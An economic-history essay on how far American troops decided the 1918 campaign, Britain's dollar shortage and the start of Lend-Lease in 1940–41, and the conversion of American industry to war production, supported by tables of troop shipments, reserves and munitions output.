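Most American troops arrived in a rush, in numbers that neither the Allies nor the Americans had expected when the United States entered the war. In the table below, the monthly figures to June 1918 come from Secretary of War Newton Baker's report to Wilson and exclude marines. Ayres gives the July figure, the number of Americans engaged in each battle, and the totals used to calculate the last row.

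| 1918 | Soldiers sent to France | Main fighting | Americans engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47,000 | – | – |
| February | 48,000 | – | – |
| March | 84,000 | German offensive on the Somme, from 21 March | 2,200 |
| April | 117,000 | German offensive on the Lys, from 9 April | 500 |
| May | 244,000 | German offensive on the Aisne, from 27 May | 27,500 |
| June | 276,000 | German offensive near Noyon, from 9 June | 27,000 |
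| July | 306,000 | German offensive around Reims, 15 July | 85,000 |
| | | Allied counter-offensive on the Marne, from 18 July | 270,000 |
| August to armistice | about 760,000 | Meuse-Argonne offensive, from 26 September | 1,200,000 |

British ships carried 49 of every 100 American soldiers who went to Europe, and American ships carried 45. The soldiers trained for an average of six months in the United States and two more in France before they entered the front line. The Allies therefore depended in the spring of 1918 on men the United States had conscripted in 1917.

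Russia's withdrawal from the war let Germany move divisions west. On 1 April 1918 Germany had 324,000 more riflemen on the Western Front than the Allies, by Ayres's count. Its first offensive came within 12 miles of Amiens, an important railway centre behind the British front. The second advanced 17 miles up the valley of the Lys. These offensives were probably Germany's best chances to drive the British back to the Channel, and French and British troops stopped them with hardly any American help.

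The Germans could break through trenches but could not keep advancing, because their infantry outpaced their guns and supplies over broken ground while the Allies brought up reserves by rail. Each attack also used up some of Germany's best remaining troops.

American divisions first made a noticeable difference in the third German offensive, which reached the Marne and turned towards Paris. The American Second Division and parts of two others helped block it at Château-Thierry. An American division had about 28,000 men, more than twice as many as a French or German one, so even a few were a substantial reinforcement. By mid-July eight were available for the French counter-offensive that took the initiative from Germany.

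The British army broke through near Amiens on 8 August 1918, with Canadian and Australian troops leading the attack. In September, 550,000 Americans took part in the capture of the Saint-Mihiel salient, a bulge in the German line. Twenty-nine American divisions held 101 miles of front, 23 per cent of the Allied line, in the second week of October. American forces suffered 120,000 casualties in the 47-day Meuse-Argonne battle.

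### How far American troops decided the war

Ayres attributes the Allied superiority in riflemen entirely to the Americans. The two sides were level in June, and by 1 November the Allies led by more than 600,000. The French and British forces were weaker by then than in the spring, so only the Americans could have increased the Allied total.

This is true of the Allied total but not of the whole change in the balance, which moved by more than 900,000 rifles between April and November. An American division at full strength had 12,250 rifles, so all 42 divisions in France would have had about 515,000, and the 29 that saw combat about 355,000. Nearly half of the change by the first count, or most of it by the second, must therefore have happened because the German army shrank. Subtracting all the American rifles still leaves the Allies with a small lead on 1 November.

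This subtraction is too simple, because without the Americans, French and British troops would have had to hold more of the front and would have suffered more losses. But it shows that the older Allied armies had worn Germany down severely. The British army took about 188,700 prisoners between 18 July and the armistice, while Ayres credits American divisions with 63,000 for the whole war. Over the four years, German battle deaths were 32 times the American total, and French deaths were 28 times the American total.

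The blockade had also weakened Germany before the Americans arrived. By the winter of 1916–17 many German city-dwellers were living largely on turnips, and industry was short of metals, rubber and oil. American entry tightened the blockade, because the United States stopped defending neutral trade and restricted its exports to Germany's neighbours. The shortages limited how long Germany could go on fighting, though historians still disagree about how much of the hunger came from the blockade and how much from bad harvests and German mismanagement.

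The American army influenced the campaign of 1918 months before it could join the fighting. At a planning conference in November 1917, General Erich Ludendorff, who directed German strategy, wanted to attack at the end of February or in early March, before the Americans could send strong forces. He had other reasons for haste, including Germany's shortages and the weakness of its allies. But without the prospect of American troops, Germany might have stayed on the defensive and kept the men it lost in the spring.

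The German admissions of defeat point to several causes. Ludendorff called 8 August the "black day" of the German army, and the attackers that day were mainly British, Canadian, Australian and French. He demanded an armistice at the end of September, as Bulgaria was leaving the war and the Allies were attacking along much of the Western Front. On 2 October his representative, Major Erich von dem Bussche, told German party leaders that tanks and the lack of replacements had made victory impossible. He did not rate American soldiers above German ones, but said they freed experienced British and French divisions to attack by taking over long stretches of the front. The next day Paul von Hindenburg, the head of the army, wrote to the new Chancellor that Germany could not replace its losses while the enemy kept bringing up fresh reserves.

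After the war Ludendorff described the United States as the deciding factor. His memoirs are weaker evidence than the statements of October 1918, since he had a reputation to protect and superior numbers were a convenient explanation for defeat. The earlier statements were meant to persuade politicians to ask for an armistice at once, and they fit the figures well. Germany was running out of men, and American troops allowed the Allies to keep attacking despite their own losses.

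Without American troops, the Allies would probably still have stopped the offensives of March and April. They might have lost more ground in the summer, and with no prospect of reinforcement, France would have been more cautious about counter-attacking. A German victory in the west was possible but less likely than a war that continued into 1919 or ended in compromise. The troops were probably decisive for an Allied victory in 1918, but less clearly so for Allied survival. The case that American credit was decisive for survival in 1917 is stronger.

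### The campaign planned for 1919

The United States contributed mainly by lending money, selling food and materials that its economy was already producing, and sending men, so "industrial mobilization" is a misleading name for most of its contribution. It had to mobilize industry to feed and clothe those men, and its powder plants were indispensable to Allied gunners. But its large programme for guns, aircraft and tanks had little effect on the fighting.

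The American government and its allies had expected a longer war. On 4 October 1918 the Allied commander, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, met Baker in the French town of Trois-Fontaines to arrange the shipment of men and munitions for a campaign in 1919. The first German peace note followed a day later. If Germany had fought on, its army would have faced thousands of American guns and airplanes the next year, and American industry might have decided the war, as people often imagine it did.

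## Britain's dollar shortage and the start of Lend-Lease, 1940–41

The Allies never repaid most of what the United States lent them during and after the First World War. Britain made its last token payment in December 1933. A few months later Congress passed the Johnson Act, which forbade Americans to lend to foreign governments in default. From 1935 the Neutrality Acts also banned arms sales to countries at war. When war began in September 1939, Britain therefore could not count on American munitions or credit.

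In November 1939 Congress replaced the arms embargo with cash and carry. Britain had the largest merchant fleet in the world, so at first it worried more about paying for the goods than about carrying them.

### Saving dollars for a three-year war

In early 1940 the Chancellor of the Exchequer put Britain's means of payment at no more than £700 million, according to *Cash and Carry*, a chapter of the official history of the British war economy (1949). About £450 million was gold, and the rest was securities that could be sold abroad. British investors owned more than £3,000 million of foreign investments, but more than half were in the sterling area, a group of mostly Empire countries that kept their reserves in London and accepted payment in pounds. Few of those sterling-area investments could have been sold for dollars.

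The British Treasury expected a three-year war and wanted to spend no more than £150 million a year of its gold and foreign currency. Britain therefore bought materials and machine tools in America and made most of its weapons at home. Where it could, it bought food from countries that would wait for payment. Even neutral Argentina agreed in October 1939 to leave its earnings in a London account, with their value guaranteed in gold.

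Unlike in 1916, Britain did not have to buy every pound that nervous foreigners wanted to sell, because it had left the gold standard in 1931. Exchange control, which required residents to get the Treasury's permission to send money abroad, kept most of the remaining dollars for the government.

The government was slow to restrict imports. In November 1939, £120 million of a £920 million import programme consisted of goods that no department had asked for and no official had licensed. Drastic cuts came only in June 1940.

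The Allies' bigger mistake was planning to spread their gold spending over three years when Germany was trying to win in the west within one. In February 1940 Britain and France decided to spend faster, but American firms had few modern aircraft to sell. Most of the money went into enlarging the firms' factories, and the aircraft came too late for France.

### The reserves run down

Winston Churchill became Prime Minister on 10 May 1940, as Germany began its attack in the west. Within days he wrote to Roosevelt that Britain would "go on paying dollars for as long as we can" and hoped to keep receiving supplies when it could no longer pay. On 3 July the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, told the American government that Britain could not pay cash indefinitely for what it now needed.

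The table shows Britain's holdings of gold and American dollars. The figures come from a Bank of England history of its wartime reserves. A pound was worth $4.03.

| Date | Gold and US dollars (£ million) | Average monthly change since previous date (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1939 | 492 | – |
| 31 December 1939 | 528 | +9 |
| 31 March 1940 | 487 | −14 |
| 30 June 1940 | 388 | −33 |
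| 30 September 1940 | 220 | −56 |
| 31 December 1940 | 103 | −39 |
| 31 March 1941 | 66 | −12 |
| 31 December 1941 | 138 | +8 |

After France fell, Britain took over French contracts with American firms worth some £200 million. A Treasury memorandum of August 1940, reprinted in the Bank of England's *Financial Relations with the U.S.A*, shows how quickly the outlook worsened. At the end of June the Treasury had expected to lose at least £410 million of gold and foreign currency over the following year. By August British buyers in New York were discussing orders that could raise the loss to about £900 million, including a scheme to buy 3,000 airplanes a month. Britain then had £290 million in gold and £200 million in American securities, and the New York market could absorb the securities only in small amounts. Even without new orders, the gold would run out by the end of December if losses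 continued at the rate of the previous six weeks.

The British Treasury was placing orders assuming that the United States would pay for them later. It called a refusal an entirely remote possibility, but it wanted to keep some gold in case it happened, because Britain could not survive without imported food and raw materials.

The gold lasted slightly longer than the Treasury feared. A later Treasury paper described the position at the end of 1940 as "theoretical bankruptcy" and put the reserves at £82 million, not £103 million. *Gold and Dollars*, a newspaper report of the time held by Papers Past, says a postwar White Paper put the low point at only £3 million, in April 1941. The lower figures probably exclude gold and dollars that Britain had already committed. The loss of reserves slowed in early 1941 largely because Britain placed few new orders while it waited for Congress to act on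 Lend-Lease.

### British money in American factories

Part of the money went into buildings and machinery. France and then Britain paid for extensions to the Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine works in Connecticut. In September 1940 the car maker Packard agreed to build 9,000 Rolls-Royce Merlin engines, 6,000 of them for Britain. In December Britain ordered 60 cargo ships from two new shipyards, in California and Maine, and paid for the yards as well.

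These investments did little for Britain in 1940. They used up dollars that could have bought finished goods, and the British Treasury counted new construction and advance payments among the main threats to its reserves. But they gave American industry a head start of a year or more on American rearmament. The historian David Edgerton argues that British money helped make the United States the "arsenal of democracy", according to *Britain's War Machine* in Reviews in History.

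### Churchill's letter and H.R. 1776

In November 1940, after Roosevelt's re-election, officials in Washington indicated that Britain would have to keep buying on cash-and-carry terms unless its position became grave and its assets were completely exhausted, according to Papers Past's *Finance Wanted Next Year*.

On 7 December Churchill sent Roosevelt a long survey of the war, most of it about ships (Churchill (1940), in *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*). Britain needed to import 43 million tons a year to keep its war effort at full strength, but goods were arriving at a rate of only 37 or 38 million. In five weeks it had lost 420,300 tons of shipping. Churchill asked for American escorts or destroyers, merchant ships, and another 2,000 combat aircraft a month.

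Churchill left money until the end of his letter to Roosevelt. Britain's orders, placed or under negotiation, came to many times the foreign currency it had left, and it would soon be unable to pay cash. He proposed no loan or other arrangement, leaving Roosevelt to decide how the supplies could continue. He expected Britain to survive the winter, and wrote that the danger of a swift, overwhelming blow against it had greatly receded.

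Within weeks, Roosevelt announced his plan to lend or lease arms, and his supporters introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 10 January 1941 as H.R. 1776. By then most Americans favoured helping Britain. In a Gallup poll in early February, 54 per cent supported the bill without qualification and 22 per cent opposed it outright. Congress divided mainly by party. The House passed the bill by 260 votes to 165 on 8 February, with only 24 Republicans in favour. The Senate passed it by 60 to 31 on 8 March, and Roosevelt signed it on 11 March.

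The Roosevelt administration wanted proof that Britain had done all it could. Under American pressure, the British Treasury took over the American Viscose Corporation, a profitable subsidiary of the textile firm Courtaulds, and sold it through a group of American banks. The Treasury received $54 million and later had to pay Courtaulds £27 million in compensation, twice what it had received. According to the Bank of England account, Britain made the sale as much for its effect on American opinion as to relieve the shortage of dollars.

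### How Lend-Lease worked

The Lend-Lease Act let the President supply defence goods to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. He could accept repayment in money, goods or any other benefit he found satisfactory.

1. *Requisition.* A British ministry decided what it needed, and British officials in Washington submitted a formal request to the American government.
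2. *Appropriation.* If the Americans approved the request, they paid for it with money that Congress had voted, starting with $7 billion in March 1941 and nearly $6 billion more in October. An American department then placed the contract.
3. *Transfer.* The goods became American government property, and the government handed them over to Britain. Until then it could decide to keep them.

Under Lend-Lease, Britain gave up some control in exchange for not having to pay. It had placed its own contracts under cash and carry, but now American officials could question each request. Whenever Congress considered more aid, it also wanted evidence that Britain had almost no money left.

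The Lend-Lease Act did not cover orders Britain had already placed. To help pay for them, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, an American government lender, agreed in July 1941 to lend Britain $425 million at 3 per cent interest. Britain pledged shares in its American companies as security and eventually borrowed $390 million.

American manufacturers feared that British rivals would use free Lend-Lease materials to take their customers. In a White Paper of September 1941, the British government promised not to use them in exports, except to meet some essential needs overseas. The promise also restricted exports made from similar materials that were scarce in the United States, even if Britain had made or bought them itself. These restrictions made it harder for Britain to earn dollars and so to do without Lend-Lease later.

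In return for Lend-Lease, the Americans also wanted commitments on post-war policy. They disliked the preference that Empire countries gave one another's goods and the exchange controls that discriminated against American exporters. In August 1941 one Bank of England official thought Britain could either accept wording that it would later have to evade or refuse openly on the Prime Minister's authority. In the Mutual Aid Agreement of 23 February 1942, Britain promised to work with the United States to end discrimination in trade and reduce tariffs. The agreement left the details for later, and the two governments argued over them for years.

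*Reverse Lend-Lease* was the help that recipients gave the United States without payment, such as food, airfields, barracks and ship repairs for American forces overseas. It came to about $7.8 billion. Britain and the Commonwealth supplied $6.8 billion of that, more than a fifth of the value of the Lend-Lease they received.

### How little arrived in 1941

Over the whole war, the British Empire received nearly two-thirds of Lend-Lease by value.

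| Recipient | Lend-Lease, 1941–45 ($ billion) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 31.4 | 65 |
| Soviet Union | 11.0 | 23 |
| France | 3.2 | 7 |
| China | 1.6 | 3 |
| Others | 1.2 | 2 |
| Total | 48.4 | 100 |

Very little of this came in the first year. In 1946 the statistician R.G.D. Allen, who had worked for the British supply mission in Washington, published estimates of where the British Empire's munitions came from. His estimates leave out food and raw materials, which the last column includes.

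| | Britain (%) | Canada (%) | United States (%) | All Lend-Lease to the Empire ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 to December 1940 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 | – |
| 1941 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| 1942 | 72.6 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 4.8 |
| 1943 | 62.4 | 8.8 | 26.9 | 9.0 |
| 1944 | 61.2 | 8.9 | 28.7 | 10.8 |

The United States supplied 11.5 per cent of the British Empire's munitions in 1941, but this figure overstates the effect of the act because Britain had bought most of them for cash. Lend-Lease provided only 2.4 per cent of the Empire's supply that year. By contrast, the White House (1944) reported more than $4 billion of aid to all the allies in the first three months of 1944.

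The delay was mostly due to lead time. Before Pearl Harbor the American government had allocated over $7.2 billion of Lend-Lease money to arms and ships and nearly $800 million to new plant, according to the *Report to the 78th Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*. In 1941 the money went mainly into contracts and factories, whose output came in 1942 and later, when American industry was growing fast.

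In 1940 and 1941 Britain defended itself mostly with British weapons, but some American deliveries outside Lend-Lease mattered out of proportion to their monetary value. In the summer of 1940, when the British army had just abandoned much of its equipment in France, the United States sold Britain about half a million old Enfield rifles left over from the production of 1917–18. That September it traded 50 old destroyers for the right to build bases on British territory.

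### Canada's gift and Mutual Aid

Canada was at war from September 1939 but outside the sterling area, so Britain needed Canadian dollars too. At first Canada let Britain run up a debt in pounds. In January 1942 it gave Britain C$1 billion to spend on Canadian goods and lent it another C$700 million without interest. The gift was supposed to last just over a year, but Britain spent it before the end of 1942. Many Canadians, particularly in Quebec, resented the gift. From May 1943 Canada sent goods instead of money under a programme called Mutual Aid, which also supplied other allies. The gift and Mutual Aid came to about C$3.4 billion, a large sum for a country of fewer than 12 million people.

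Canada supplied food, ammunition, escort ships and nearly 9 per cent of the Empire's munitions in the later years of the war. It would probably have done much of this without Lend-Lease, but it could not have replaced the United States, because its economy was far smaller and its factories needed American components, which it had to buy with US dollars. In April 1941 the United States agreed to charge the components used in British orders to Britain's Lend-Lease account. Without that arrangement, Canada would have had trouble expanding its output as much as it did.

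### A rich country without dollars

Accounts of 1940–41 usually describe Britain as having almost run out of money, and the figures for its reserves support this. Britain had £103 million left at the end of December 1940, which would have lasted less than three months at the rate reserves had fallen in the last quarter of the year.

Edgerton's *Britain's War Machine* (2011) disputes the picture of British weakness. It describes a rich industrial power with a worldwide empire and trading network, which made more aircraft than Germany in 1940 and had good reason to expect victory. Britain was the world's largest importer before and after the war, according to the Times Higher Education piece of the same title. On this view, relying on imports was a sensible choice. Lend-Lease was likewise a sign of strength, according to Logos' *Review of Britain's War Machine*, because it freed British workers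 and materials for other war uses. Merrick's *Gilding Postwar Britain* quotes Edgerton calling it a "division of labour" between allies.

Less than 5 per cent of British workers were on the land, while Germany needed 27 per cent of its workers there to feed its people. Importing food let Britain put a much larger share of its people into the forces and factories. A country can use more than it produces if it has *net imports*, meaning that it receives more goods from abroad than it sends out. Lend-Lease raised Britain's net imports by supplying it with more goods and by allowing it to make fewer goods for export. By 1943 the volume of British exports was less than a third of its 1938 level.

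HistoryNet fairly criticizes Edgerton for overlooking the financial crisis that led to Lend-Lease. Britain had great wealth, but in 1940 it could turn very little of it into dollars. Its overseas securities, with a face value of perhaps £3,500 million, could help it buy American steel only if someone with dollars wanted them.

Still, running out of dollars did not necessarily leave Britain unable to fight. Edgerton argues persuasively that Britain could defend itself mostly without American help. He is less persuasive about its ability to attack Germany on a large scale, for which Churchill himself wanted American bombers, ships and tanks.

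### What Britain could have done without Lend-Lease

If Congress had rejected H.R. 1776 and no other American credit had replaced it, Britain would probably have gone without such credit only until the United States entered the war in December 1941. The American government would hardly have refused to supply an ally after that. The first question is therefore whether Britain could have got through those nine months.

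A rough calculation suggests that Britain could have managed without American aid from March to December 1941. In those months the Empire received about $1.1 billion of Lend-Lease, and Britain drew $350 million of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation loan, which together come to about £355 million. British reserves rose by about £70 million over the same period. Without the aid, Britain would therefore have had to find or do without roughly £285 million of supplies, or £220 million if it had let its reserves fall to nothing. The larger figure is about 8 per cent of nine months' British government spending at the 1941–42 rate.

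In its memorandum of August 1940, the Treasury believed that the Belgian, Dutch and Norwegian governments in exile held another £370 million in gold between them, and it expected them to be very reluctant to part with it. Britain did borrow £25 million from Belgium. If the United States had refused to help, Britain would have pressed the three governments much harder, though some of the gold may have been out of reach.

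Britain also acquired about £11 million of gold a month in 1941 and 1942, much of it from South Africa. South Africa sold its gold for pounds partly because London was the Empire's banker, but the Treasury wondered whether South Africa would keep accepting them if London's own gold ran out. Argentina might also have stopped accepting pounds.

Britain could therefore have *fought on defensively* in 1941. It would have cancelled most of its American aircraft orders and kept its dollars for oil, steel, machine tools and the food it could not get elsewhere. British factories were already making the fighters that defended the country. The main danger was at sea. As in 1917, replacing American food with Australian would have taken more ships, which Britain was already short of. Rations would have been smaller, and the campaigns in Africa and the bombing of Germany would have suffered.

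Without Lend-Lease or Canadian aid, Britain would eventually have had to reduce its armed forces to produce exports. In the official history's account, this would have meant a smaller air force and navy, a much smaller war industry, and far fewer divisions in Normandy, if there had been a landing there at all. This seems right, because American supplies made up more than a quarter of the Empire's munitions in 1943 and 1944, and Britain would also have lost the output of the workers it moved into export industries. Even then, it would have had trouble selling enough in the United States, where tariffs were high and American firms made most of the same goods.

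Britain would have been most tempted to negotiate with Germany in the summer of 1940, before its dollars ran out. In May the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, told the cabinet that without full American economic and financial support they did not think Britain could continue the war with any chance of success. The case for fighting on therefore depended partly on expected American help, months before the Lend-Lease bill was introduced in Congress. A clear American refusal that summer would have strengthened the ministers who wanted to find out Hitler's terms.

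By March 1941 the pressure to negotiate was weaker. Britain had survived the air attacks of the previous summer, and from June most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union. If Congress had rejected H.R. 1776, the Lend-Lease bill, it would have severely damaged British morale and might have brought down Churchill's government, but it would not have forced his successor to make peace. Britain would probably have survived 1941 without Lend-Lease, but the aid was much more likely decisive for its ability to take the offensive in 1943 and 1944, provided Germany had not won in the east first.

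## How American industry was turned to war production, 1940–44

When Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act in March 1941, American factories could not yet make most of the weapons it promised. By late 1943 they were making almost as many munitions as all the other countries at war combined, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. Some of the increase came from workers and machines that the Depression had left idle. The rest came from new factories, longer hours and goods that civilians went without. The proportions matter because a country gives up little when it puts idle workers on war orders, but loses other output when it moves busy ones.

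### Idle capacity in 1939–40

*Idle capacity* means unemployed or underused workers, plant and materials that a country can put to work without taking them from other production. The United States had much of it after ten years of depression. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff 2025) puts unemployment at 10.9 per cent in May 1940, when Germany invaded France. *Industrial Mobilization* gives a figure of 8.1 million unemployed that year, nearly 15 per cent of the labour force. Estimates differ partly because some count people on government work relief as unemployed.

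Steel mills made about 53 million tons in 1939, when they could have made about 82 million. By 1941 they were making 83 million, mostly in furnaces built before the war. Annual output rose by only another 7 million tons by 1944, so idle furnaces supplied roughly four-fifths of the wartime increase. Car makers also had spare capacity, having built 5.3 million cars and trucks in 1929 but only 3.6 million in 1939.

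The country had almost no idle capacity for making weapons. In July 1940 its munitions industry could produce 30 tons of smokeless powder and 12 tons of TNT a day, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025). The powder capacity was about a twentieth of the 1917–18 rate, because manufacturers had since closed most of their wartime plants. The government's own arsenals could meet about 5 per cent of the Army's wartime needs, and four-fifths of their machine tools were more than 18 years old.

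Historians disagree about when the slack ran out. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, describes the economy as close to full employment by the attack on Pearl Harbor, while *Industrial Mobilization* counts five million unemployed at the end of 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, puts the change from surplus to shortage in 1942. On any of these dates, the slack was nearly gone before the United States made most of its weapons. Field estimates that barely 5 per cent of real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war, and only one in twelve of the aircraft built, came before Pearl Harbor. By then, much of the idle capacity had gone into civilian goods because people with new jobs were buying cars and refrigerators.

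### Paying for new factories

Businessmen were wary of building arms factories. Many had expanded for the First World War and then lost their customers, and in the 1930s a Senate committee accused the large firms of profiteering. A plant that could make only shells would be worth little once the war ended.

The government took over most of the risk of building war plants. An act of October 1940 let firms write off the cost of approved plants against tax over five years, much less time than a factory lasts. The Defense Plant Corporation, a government agency, built and owned factories itself. Private contractors ran them and could buy them after the war. Jaworski and Fishback put the corporation's spending at $7 billion and its share of American industrial capacity in June 1945 at 10 to 13 per cent. It was most important in aircraft, aluminium, magnesium and synthetic rubber.

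New forms of contract also protected firms. From the summer of 1940 the armed services could sign *cost-plus-fixed-fee* contracts, under which the government repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fee agreed in advance. A firm could hardly lose money on such a contract, but had little reason to economize. In all, the federal government paid for between two-thirds and three-quarters of wartime investment in plant and equipment.

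Factory construction cost about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, and then fell. Until late 1942 the United States was using scarce steel and labour for buildings that would produce weapons later, while Germany got more arms out of the factories it had. The country spent more on factories in 1942 than in the two previous years together, which casts doubt on Hacker's claim that most of the new munitions plants were running before the United States entered the war. The claim may be true of the earliest powder and shell works, and of some plants that Britain and France had paid for.

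Idle capacity could not have done the work of some of the new plants. American rubber imports fell from 265,000 tons in the last quarter of 1941 to 11,000 tons in the third quarter of 1942, after Japan conquered south-east Asia. The national stockpile held enough for about a year of peacetime use. New synthetic rubber plants produced about 230,000 tons in 1943 and more than 800,000 in the last year of the war. Aluminium capacity also rose, from 300 million pounds a year to 2.3 billion.

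### Machine tools and the end of car production

A new factory needed *machine tools*, the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal to shape. In 1941 officials surveyed industry and found that a shortage of machine tools was delaying defence production more than any other shortage. Most machine tool makers were small firms, and they needed machine tools themselves to expand. Their shipments rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942. Once the war factories had their equipment, orders dropped steeply.

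Car factories already had tools and skilled workers, but kept using them to make cars for most of 1941. In July Leon Henderson, who ran the government's price office, ordered cuts in car production. The industrialists in the Office of Production Management, which was supposed to direct rearmament, objected, and Roosevelt gave them Henderson's authority over civilian supply. The government still imposed restrictions that autumn, stopping non-essential construction on 9 October and banning copper from almost all civilian products on 21 October.

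After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt replaced the office with a War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former senior executive of the retailer Sears. One of Nelson's first orders ended civilian car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February 1942. The industry had employed half a million people and used 80 per cent of the country's rubber and a third of its lead, so the order freed materials as well as workers. During the war, car companies made more than half of American aircraft engines, a third of the machine guns and about a fifth of all munitions.

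Smaller firms converted too. International Silver, a tableware maker, switched to producing surgical instruments, automatic rifles and up to three million gasoline bombs a month.

A factory produces little while it is changing over to a new product. Rockoff gives the example of Ford, whose output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year when it replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, because it had to retool the whole line. In 1942 a large part of the American metalworking industry went through a similar changeover simultaneously.

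### Were the targets feasible?

In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks in 1943. The Army and Navy added their own requirements, bringing the total for 1943 to about $93 billion.

Simon Kuznets, an economist who had helped create American national income statistics, tested whether industry could meet the military programme. He worked for the War Production Board's Planning Committee, which Robert Nathan chaired. Kuznets estimated the economy's total output for the year, subtracted the minimum that civilians and industry would need, and compared the remainder with the programme. He made similar comparisons for raw materials, plant and labour, and concluded that industry could produce only about four-fifths of what the services wanted.

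Setting a target too high would have disrupted production as a whole, as well as leaving the last fifth unmade. If every programme starts and none gets all its materials, factories fill up with tanks that lack engines and aircraft that lack propellers, as they had with unfinished guns in 1918. The services' own estimates of the materials they needed were unreliable. Their joint munitions board had calculated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war, but the true figure was nearly a million tons.

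General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, rejected the study in September 1942 and recommended hiding it from thoughtful people. After angry meetings in October, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion, mostly by reducing equipment for the ground forces. Jim Lacey argues in *Keep from All Thoughtful Men* (2011) that the economists also helped persuade the Army that it could not invade France before 1944. Shortages of ships and landing craft, and British opposition, were also reasons not to invade earlier.

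In 1940, according to Ilzetzki, Kuznets and Nathan had doubted that the country could meet Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 aircraft, but in 1944 it built nearly twice that many. Their judgment in 1942 was more accurate. Factories delivered 47,836 military aircraft and 23,884 tanks that year, and 85,898 aircraft and 29,497 tanks in 1943, all far below the targets set in January 1942. These shortfalls are not a clean test of their judgment, since the services cut their tank orders partly because they needed other things more.

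### The Controlled Materials Plan

Until 1943 the government tried to direct materials with *priority ratings*, which required a mill to fill its highest-rated orders first. The armed services wanted high ratings for everything, and once most orders had them, mills could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make next.

The War Production Board announced a different system, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. It allocated steel, copper and aluminium each quarter.

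1. *Claims.* Each manufacturer listed the metal it needed for one unit of its product. Subcontractors passed their lists to the main contractor, who added them up and sent the total to the agency buying the weapon, such as the Army or the Maritime Commission.
2. *Division.* The board compared all the agencies' claims with the metal it expected to have, and gave each agency a fixed amount.
3. *Allotments.* Each agency divided its metal among its main contractors. They kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their suppliers.

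A firm that made gears for tanks got its steel from the tank programme's share. If the Army wanted more tanks than its allotment allowed, it had to give up some trucks or guns. This forced the services to choose, which the priority ratings had never done.

The plan came too late to explain most of the increase in American war production, though it gets much of the credit. It was fully in force only from the third quarter of 1943, and munitions output peaked that November. The plan probably did more to keep output balanced near the peak than to raise it in 1942. Authority at the top of the administration was also unclear until May 1943, when James Byrnes became head of a new Office of War Mobilization. Before then, only Roosevelt could settle a dispute between two agencies.

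### Munitions output beside the other powers

The table gives Goldsmith's estimates of combat munitions, which Mark Harrison reprinted in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. Goldsmith had headed economics and planning at the War Production Board.

| $ billion, 1944 prices | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
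| 1941 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1942 | 20.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 1943 | 38.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1944 | 42.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 |

In 1941 the United States made fewer weapons than Britain, the Soviet Union or Germany. In 1942 its output more than quadrupled and was nearly double that of Germany and Japan together.

Even without American output, Britain and the Soviet Union together outproduced Germany in every year, by more than two to one in 1942. This is evidence against the claim that American factories alone tipped the balance, but it is incomplete, because both countries' arms industries used American materials and Germany could also draw on Italian and occupied industry. Still, the figures mean that American weapons mostly added a margin for attack, above all in the air, at sea and against Japan.

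*Industrial Mobilization* argues that the weapons came from a very large industrial economy that had changed what it made, rather than from a miracle. An American munitions worker produced about twice as much as a German one in 1944, but American factory workers had held an even larger lead before the war. Total industrial production rose by 45 per cent between 1941 and 1944, not much more than the 38 per cent rise in the peacetime boom of 1921–24.

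### Where the increase came from

The next table roughly divides American output into war and everything else, using defence purchases as a share of gross national product in each year. The first column is the index of real output in *Industrial Mobilization*.

| 1939 total = 100 | Total output | War | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 1940 | 108 | 2 | 106 |
| 1941 | 125 | 14 | 111 |
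| 1942 | 137 | 43 | 94 |
| 1943 | 149 | 62 | 87 |
| 1944 | 152 | 63 | 89 |

Between 1939 and 1944 war output rose by 62 points. Growth of the whole economy supplied 52 of them, and reduced civilian production supplied 10. But in the most important year, from 1941 to 1942, war output rose by 29 points while the economy grew by only 12, so reduced civilian production supplied the other 17. These figures are approximate because there is no reliable way to compare the value of military and civilian goods, such as bombers and refrigerators.

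The civilian goods that disappeared were mainly cars, appliances, houses and ordinary business investment. Consumer spending fell in 1942 but, in the series Rockoff uses, stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war. Robert Higgs and other economists distrust that series because official prices did not reflect shortages or lower quality.

Between 1940 and 1944 civilian employment rose by about 6.5 million and the armed forces by about 11 million, while unemployment fell by 7.5 million. The unemployed therefore supplied about two-fifths of the extra workers and soldiers. The other ten million came from population growth and from women, teenagers and older people who had not been looking for work.

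The total hours worked in American factories almost doubled between 1939 and 1944. Factory employment grew by 63 per cent, and the average factory week lengthened from under 38 hours to about 45. The extra workers accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in total hours.

New plant was the other large source. According to Field, government-owned factories and equipment added 8 per cent to the stock of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944. Aircraft makers' floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943. Firms also ran their plants for longer hours. By the end of 1942 the median airframe factory was running at 52 per cent of its round-the-clock capacity, compared with about 35 per cent in peacetime.

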